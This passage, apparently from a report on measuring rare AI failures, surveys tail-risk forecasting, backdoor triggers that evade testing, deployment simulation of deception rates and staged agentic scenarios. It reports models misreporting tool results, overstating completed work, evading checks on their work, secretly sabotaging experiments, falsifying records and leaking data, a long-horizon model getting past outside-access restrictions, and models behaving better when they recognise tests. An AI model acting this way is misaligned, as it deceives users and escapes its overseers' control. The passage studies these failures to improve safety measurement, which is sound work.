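These tests favored the method because each test set and the later queries came from the same generated pool. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports good forecasts with the same advantage, since its reworded requests were split at random. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six.

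*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* tried the method on real users' prompts from toxic conversations in WildChat, a public collection. It forecast the risk that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 63.

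The same paper separates the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise from the small number of scores, which on average makes the forecast too high when it is based on the ten highest scores. This probably explains why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The second comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if high scores become rare more slowly than a straight line implies, and too high if they become rare faster. The third arises when the test happens to lack a rare kind of input that is more dangerous than the rest.

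A hidden trigger is the extreme case. Suppose the model from the worked example is unchanged except for a backdoor that makes it comply 99% of the time when a query contains a certain phrase, which appears in one query in 20,000.

A test of 1,000 random queries has a 95% chance of containing no trigger. In that case, the ten highest scores are the same as before, the line fits them equally well, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is still about 2%. But those 100,000 queries will contain about five triggers on average, and they have a 99.3% chance of containing at least one. The true worst-query risk is therefore almost certainly 99%, though the line predicts a risk that high only about once in 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> queries.

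A good fit is no evidence against this, because it only describes the mechanism that produced the tested scores. A more sophisticated curve would fail in the same way, since the 1,000 scores contain no information about the trigger. In the 5% of tests that do include a trigger, the developer will see the failure directly and won't need a forecast.

Checking that test queries look like real ones doesn't solve the problem either. A test set without the trigger differs from actual use in only 0.005% of queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* proves that two score distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures yet differ by any amount far enough into the tail.

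The paper changes the model instead of the forecasting method. It fine-tunes the model so that a line fitted to scores from a small test predicts the worst scores in a larger set. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords and also greatly lowered the risk of a leak. However, the training data included the rare adversarial prompts that had caused the bad forecasts, and a developer can't train on a trigger they don't know about.

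### Estimating a failure without finding one

The Alignment Research Center wants estimates that don't depend on finding an input that makes the model fail, because it doubts that adversarial training can prevent every catastrophe. Ordinary users may try inputs the red team never considered, and attackers may search harder than it did. A capable system might also behave well on purpose whenever it suspects it is in training. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

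The center argues that a deceptive system would sometimes mistake a test for the real world. This mistake might be far too rare to appear in a sample, but it would still be much more likely than an honest system carrying out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. An estimate could therefore be quite inaccurate and still distinguish the two systems.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in a setting where the answer could be checked. They fed random tokens to small models with one, two or four layers and tried to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

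They compared two approaches. Importance sampling, used here on inputs instead of answers, has to find some inputs that produce the target token. Activation extrapolation needs no such input. It records the model's activations, the numbers computed inside it, on ordinary inputs and infers how often more extreme values would occur. One version splits each set of activations into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder. A thousand recorded inputs yield a million artificial combinations, some of which may produce the token even if no recorded input did. The estimate is right only if the two parts vary independently.

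Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was a setback for the center, because importance sampling has to find failing inputs.

### Multilevel splitting

The search method of Eshra and colleagues, described in the first section, is a form of multilevel splitting. They used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes at least 20,000 tokens in response to prompts from their artificial distribution:

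1. They ran 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. They varied the prompts behind those answers, keeping only variations that also reached 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this new set had at least 1,719.
3. Repeating the procedure raised the level to 8,118 tokens.
4. In the final set, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, and it took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with that many prompts would have found only about one such answer on average, so its estimate would have been very uncertain.

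The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of such a long answer was 54.5% under one artificial distribution and 0.93% under another. The method agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases the researchers checked, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the last-layer activations of Wu and Hilton's small models. The score is the margin by which the target token beats or trails its strongest competitor, so activations can score higher by coming closer to producing the token, even if they don't produce it. The method therefore needs no input text that triggers the event.

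The method needs a distribution to draw activations from, and the researchers fitted one to ordinary inputs. Some of the extreme activations this distribution generates may not correspond to any possible text. It could also miss a hidden trigger, because the trigger's activations might be unlike any in the data used for the fit.

### Scoring estimates of rare events

Even when the true probability is known, it isn't obvious which of two wrong estimates is better. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

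q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

If the true probability is one in a million, this loss and the ordinary squared error lead to opposite conclusions:

| Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 8.1 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 8.1 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 6.7 |
| Zero | 1.0 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | infinite |

A method that always estimates zero has 1/81 the squared error of one that overestimates by a factor of ten. The Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety work, but a single estimate of zero makes the total loss infinite.

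Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They found that without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. This weakens the earlier evidence for importance sampling.

They propose a more general loss:

∫<sub>q</sub><sup>p</sup> (t − q)(t + ε)<sup>−α</sup> dt

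The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε is negligible, α = 1.5 penalizes a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally, and higher values penalize the underestimate more. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. For every setting, the loss is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by reporting their honest estimate.

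The best method depended on α. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With heavier penalties for underestimates, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. This bias would be useful in an audit for catastrophic risk but would cause many false alarms elsewhere.

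For the rarest tokens, the benchmark is uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the benchmark value has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence rather than a safety guarantee, because all of them come from tiny models and single tokens.

### Estimates from a model's structure

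The Alignment Research Center's later plan is to calculate such probabilities from an understanding of how the model works. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the center, gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup>. Observing it once through ordinary sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

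The calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden trigger switches on all three, each can still have a probability of one in a million, but the catastrophe then has that probability too, and the calculation underestimates it by a factor of a trillion. The center therefore wants a detailed explanation of the network's structure, which an algorithm would use to find such connections. The explanation would probably be too complicated for a person to read.

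So far, the methods work mainly in simplified settings. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 result by researchers including Hilton and Christiano, whose methods outperformed sampling on wide networks with random parameters, in some cases even for rare events. Networks trained on real data have far more structure. This could make them harder to explain, but it also gives a good explanation a larger advantage over sampling.

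Even testers who understood the model completely would not necessarily know which inputs it will receive. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a deceptive system might wait for an input that its testers don't know about or can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day. An estimate based on the testers' own inputs would not account for this case. The center hopes its estimates can eventually include whatever information the system has about the inputs it will face.

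## Deception and harm measured in real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe a way to use records of what users asked an old model to forecast how often a new one will deceive its users or give them harmful answers. They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

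Most of the forecasts were good enough for planning. But they are averages over ordinary chat, so they are much weaker evidence about agents that work alone for hours or about users in a mental health crisis.

### Replaying old conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a user's message.
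2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have an AI auditor search these answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have an AI grader count the answers that show each known kind of misbehavior. Their share is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions, and most of the other nine cover some form of deception. The table gives six of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

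| Behavior | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
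| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. GPT-5.4 misreported tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

The simulation also correctly predicted whether harmful content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 categories whose rates changed by at least half, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests. Those tests consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so they are useful for finding failures but are a poor sample of what users ask.

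For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tested a simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, and it did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It had a clearer advantage in the categories where the rate changed by at least half, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11. The researchers settled the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the results.

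A company needs these rates to estimate totals. At 206.8 per 100,000, a service that gives 100 million answers a day will misreport tool results about 207,000 times a day. This calculation holds only for traffic similar to the sample, which left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

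### Too low by a factor of 21

The largest forecasting error, in the last row of the table, was for a behavior that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. GPT-5.4 did it 21 times as often as they had forecast. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only three.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, so that the conversations matched exactly. Most of the error remained in the categories where it was largest, so it came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect a mismatch in their sampling software, which they have since fixed.

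A larger sample would not have helped, because it reduces only random error. The usual error bars also leave out systematic error, so a developer's forecast could have been very precise and still wrong by a factor of 21.

The step that searches for new misbehavior did better. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later reconstruction showed that the audit would have found it before the model's release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it covers only one fairly common behavior.

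### What 700,000 conversations can rule out

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They conclude that any new kind occurred in less than 0.00286% of conversations.

The rule of three, which assumes that the audit would notice even a single case, would give a bound of 3/700,000, or about 0.0004%. The audit's threshold of 0.00286% is nearly seven times higher because it is based on a weaker assumption, that the audit would notice any kind of misbehavior with at least ten cases. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. Allowing for up to ten new kinds of misbehavior raises the chance of missing at least one to no more than 5%.

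The threshold is low, but at 100 million conversations a day it still allows about 2,900 daily cases of a behavior nobody has identified. The threshold also depends on the audit never missing ten cases among 700,000, and the main evidence for this is calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 9.5%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30 million simulated conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have ten such failures daily. The researchers suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, as importance sampling does. They add that this would still miss failures caused by new abilities that were never used in old conversations.

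### The same models on other conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its private records, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection from 2023 and 2024 in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* By the rule of three, a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

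The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11, which is good for data that was two to three years old. WildChat even revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right rate.

The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, with raw errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the average error they report across all the misalignment categories, which is only 3.6-fold even though most of those categories are among the six. They may have handled behaviors with no observed cases differently in the two calculations. Larger errors in the six categories are still plausible, because WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no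 more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Rates for coding agents also depend on which sessions are measured. In SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding sessions, 1.9% of sessions contain a severe case of an agent evading or weakening a check on its work, and 1.8% contain a severe case of an agent overstating its success.

The 1.9% is unevenly distributed. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, perhaps because that user's sessions included explicit rules for code review. Many other sessions had no checks to evade, so they lowered the average without showing that the agent would have respected a check.

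Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using a judge model to decide whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages scenarios meant to provoke serious misbehavior. Rankings by the two measures agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. A model's behavior in ordinary chat may indicate something about its behavior when the stakes are high, or common, minor failures may dominate Petri's overall score too. In the second case, the agreement is not evidence about the rare failures that Petri was built to find.

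### More actions, more chances

An agent that is very unlikely to take an unwanted action at any one step can still be likely to take one during a long task. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one unwanted action is then 1% in a task with 100 steps, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000.

Real long tasks can be worse than this calculation implies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and the company paused access to it.

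In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and kept trying for about an hour until it got past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

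Based on the earlier models' record on this task, the estimated risk would have been zero for any number of steps. The formula assumes that each step carries the same small risk, but the risk can grow as the task goes on because a persistent model changes its approach after each failure.

Counting bad actions can also miss the problem entirely. OpenAI found that each step in a long task could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It therefore added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and what they missed was of low severity. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the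 following weeks. It did not publish the number of tasks, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

Deployment simulation could help here if the simulated tools behaved like real ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. One model simulated the tools, and another tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. With no extra information, the simulation passed for the real session 11.6% of the time. With the project's code, past tool responses and other context, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

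### From rates to numbers of people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a very small percentage of them is a large number of people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
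| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because some people show more than one sign. The message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs, which the user figure leaves out. The table counts people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure harm that the chatbot caused.

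OpenAI also warns about false positives. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 0.17% of users, and about 59% of the flags would be wrong. The true numbers could therefore be well below those in the table, or above them if the detector misses many cases.

GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 answers. Most users express no such beliefs, so most answers had none to reinforce. An average over all traffic is therefore a poor measure of how often the model responds badly to users who do express them.

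A better denominator would be the number of messages that do express them. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is about 10 messages in 100,000. Dividing 5.2 failures per 100,000 answers by that figure would give a failure rate of about one half, but this estimate is unsound because the two figures come from different periods and use different definitions. Even if messages that could trigger this failure were 20 times as common as OpenAI's figure, the model would have failed on 2.6% of them, which is 500 times the rate for all answers.

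OpenAI tests difficult conversations about mental health separately. On more than 1,000 of them, its October 2025 model met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the 8% failure rate doesn't apply to distressed users in general. The company estimates that the update reduced inadequate answers to challenging mental health conversations in real traffic by 65%.

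Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a broader kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They counted conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, or in which the user left moral judgments or important personal decisions to the model. They call this disempowerment potential because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterward.

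About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues consider the 0.048% figure a lower bound, since people may not realize this has happened to them or may never return to mention it.

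The rate depended heavily on the topic. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of the total.

The overall average can fall while the number of people at risk rises. Suppose a behavior affects 8% of a chatbot's 20 million conversations about relationships and 0.5% of its 80 million conversations about software. The average is 2%, or 2 million conversations. If the software conversations double, the average falls to 1.3%, but the number of affected conversations rises to 2.4 million.

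Average user satisfaction would not reveal the problem either, because users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general.

### Whether the harm falls on a few people

Sharma and colleagues did not track users across conversations, so the 76,000 conversations a day could come from 76,000 people having one each or 7,600 people having ten each.

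OpenAI's estimates cover both users and messages, so they allow a rough check of how concentrated these messages are among users. Suppose the average user sends 20 messages a week, which is consistent with OpenAI's estimates but not based on them. A thousand users then send 20,000 messages, of which two show signs of psychosis or mania. If such messages were scattered at random, they would come from about two users. OpenAI estimates 0.7 users per thousand, so each of them sends about three such messages a week on average. If the average user sent more than 20 messages, the concentration would be greater.

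*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that emotionally charged conversations came largely from a small group of heavy users. It warns that an average over the whole platform may hide effects on this group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites studies that link signs of emotional dependence to heavy use. These links are correlations, and people who are already lonely or unwell may use chatbots more.

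Heavy users would face more risk even if every message were equally risky. Suppose each reply has a one in a million chance of doing serious harm. Over a year, someone who sends 10 messages a week has about a 0.05% chance of being harmed, while someone who sends 500 a day has about a 17% chance.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports from chatbot users and people who know them. Delusions appear in 55% of the reports. In 23%, the person used a chatbot for most of their waking hours, or repeatedly for at least eight hours at a time or overnight. The reports describe harm in much more detail than a percentage can, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many people use chatbots that intensively and come to no harm.

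Bad answers also cluster in certain conversations. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, found that conversations where the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. This difference is modest, but it makes these conversations a good place to look for failures. A company could show how concentrated harmful answers are among users by publishing how many its most affected 0.1% receive.

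### Deception in staged scenarios

Ordinary chat gives a model few opportunities for serious sabotage, so researchers invent situations that provide them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated jobs and ran each scenario 20 times per model.

In one scenario, managers at an AI company overruled an agent's objection to an experiment, and the researchers counted how often the agent secretly changed the experiment while presenting it as normal. In another, the founder of a failing company asked an agent for help that involved hiding a suspicious payment, and the researchers counted how often the agent falsified records. In the last, an agent discovered that its company was publishing a misleading safety result, and the researchers counted how often it sent confidential information outside the company.

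| Model | Secret sabotage | Falsified records | Unauthorized disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

A single deception score would hide most of the information in this table. DeepSeek V4 never secretly sabotaged the experiment but falsified records every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged it most often but falsified records less often than many other models.

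Ten of the 12 models in the sabotage scenario showed no secret sabotage in a combined 200 runs. By the rule of three, the average rate for those ten is probably below 1.5%. But each model had only 20 runs, and 20 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 14%.

Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios in which models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often agents deceive people at work. They refined the sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody looked as hard for its weak points. The 11 cases do show that Gemini 3.1 Pro can behave this way and that the behavior recurs in the same situation.

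Nearly all the rates in this section depend on AI judges, and the same study found a weakness in them. The researchers showed judges transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. The right answer was always "no". When the prompt stated that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 85.6% of the time. When the prompt stated that a "yes" would have that consequence instead, its error rate was 16.7%.

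A stricter definition of compliance lowered the figure from 85.6% to 6.7%, though the judge then often declined to answer. Judges from other companies made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. A judge can therefore be accurate on average and still wrong about most cases of one kind.

### When a model recognizes a test

Tests are most useful when models behave in them as they would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make it behave differently. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness for GPT-5.2 in three settings. Their scheming tests, which check whether a model secretly works against the people it serves, come from 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research.

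| Measure | Scheming tests | Simulated deployment | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested for alignment | 26.8% | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 61.9% | 0.076% | 0.12% |
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, identifies the conversation as a test | 99.99% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The 26.8% average is misleading. It pools 15 tests, but one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied around 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. That test had a rate of 43.7% and accounts for about 97% of all the cases. Eight of the other tests had a rate of zero. If every test counted equally, the average would be about 4.5%.

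The last row of the table is more worrying because it shows that the model could identify almost every test when asked. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The copy's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

The rule of three requires trials that are independent and resemble real use, so it is unreliable when a model can recognize tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real situations but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of tests. A developer who runs 10,000 tests gets only about 100 that the model doesn't recognize, and has a 90% chance of seeing no misbehavior. If none appears, applying the rule to all 10,000 tests gives an upper bound of 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate. The correct bound, based on the 100 unrecognized tests, is 3%.

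Running more tests of the same kind may not help. If they all share a clue that reveals they are tests, the model will recognize all of them, and further clean results will add no evidence about how it behaves in real use. Comparisons before and after training have the same problem. If a model takes fewer covert actions in tests after training, it may have become more honest or better at recognizing the tests, and the lower rate alone cannot show which.

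There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, it did so about 7% of the time, up from 0%. The suppression may have affected the model in other ways, but a developer who relied on the original 0% could have been badly misled.

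Models don't always behave better when they recognize that they might be in a test. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there are too few runs to show whether the rates differ.

Simulated deployment avoids most of this problem because its prompts come from real users. GPT-5.2 suspected it was being tested about as rarely in simulated deployment as in real conversations. But a model could still pass by misbehaving too rarely to be caught in the sample, and *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* shows that current models can take an action very rarely when instructed to.
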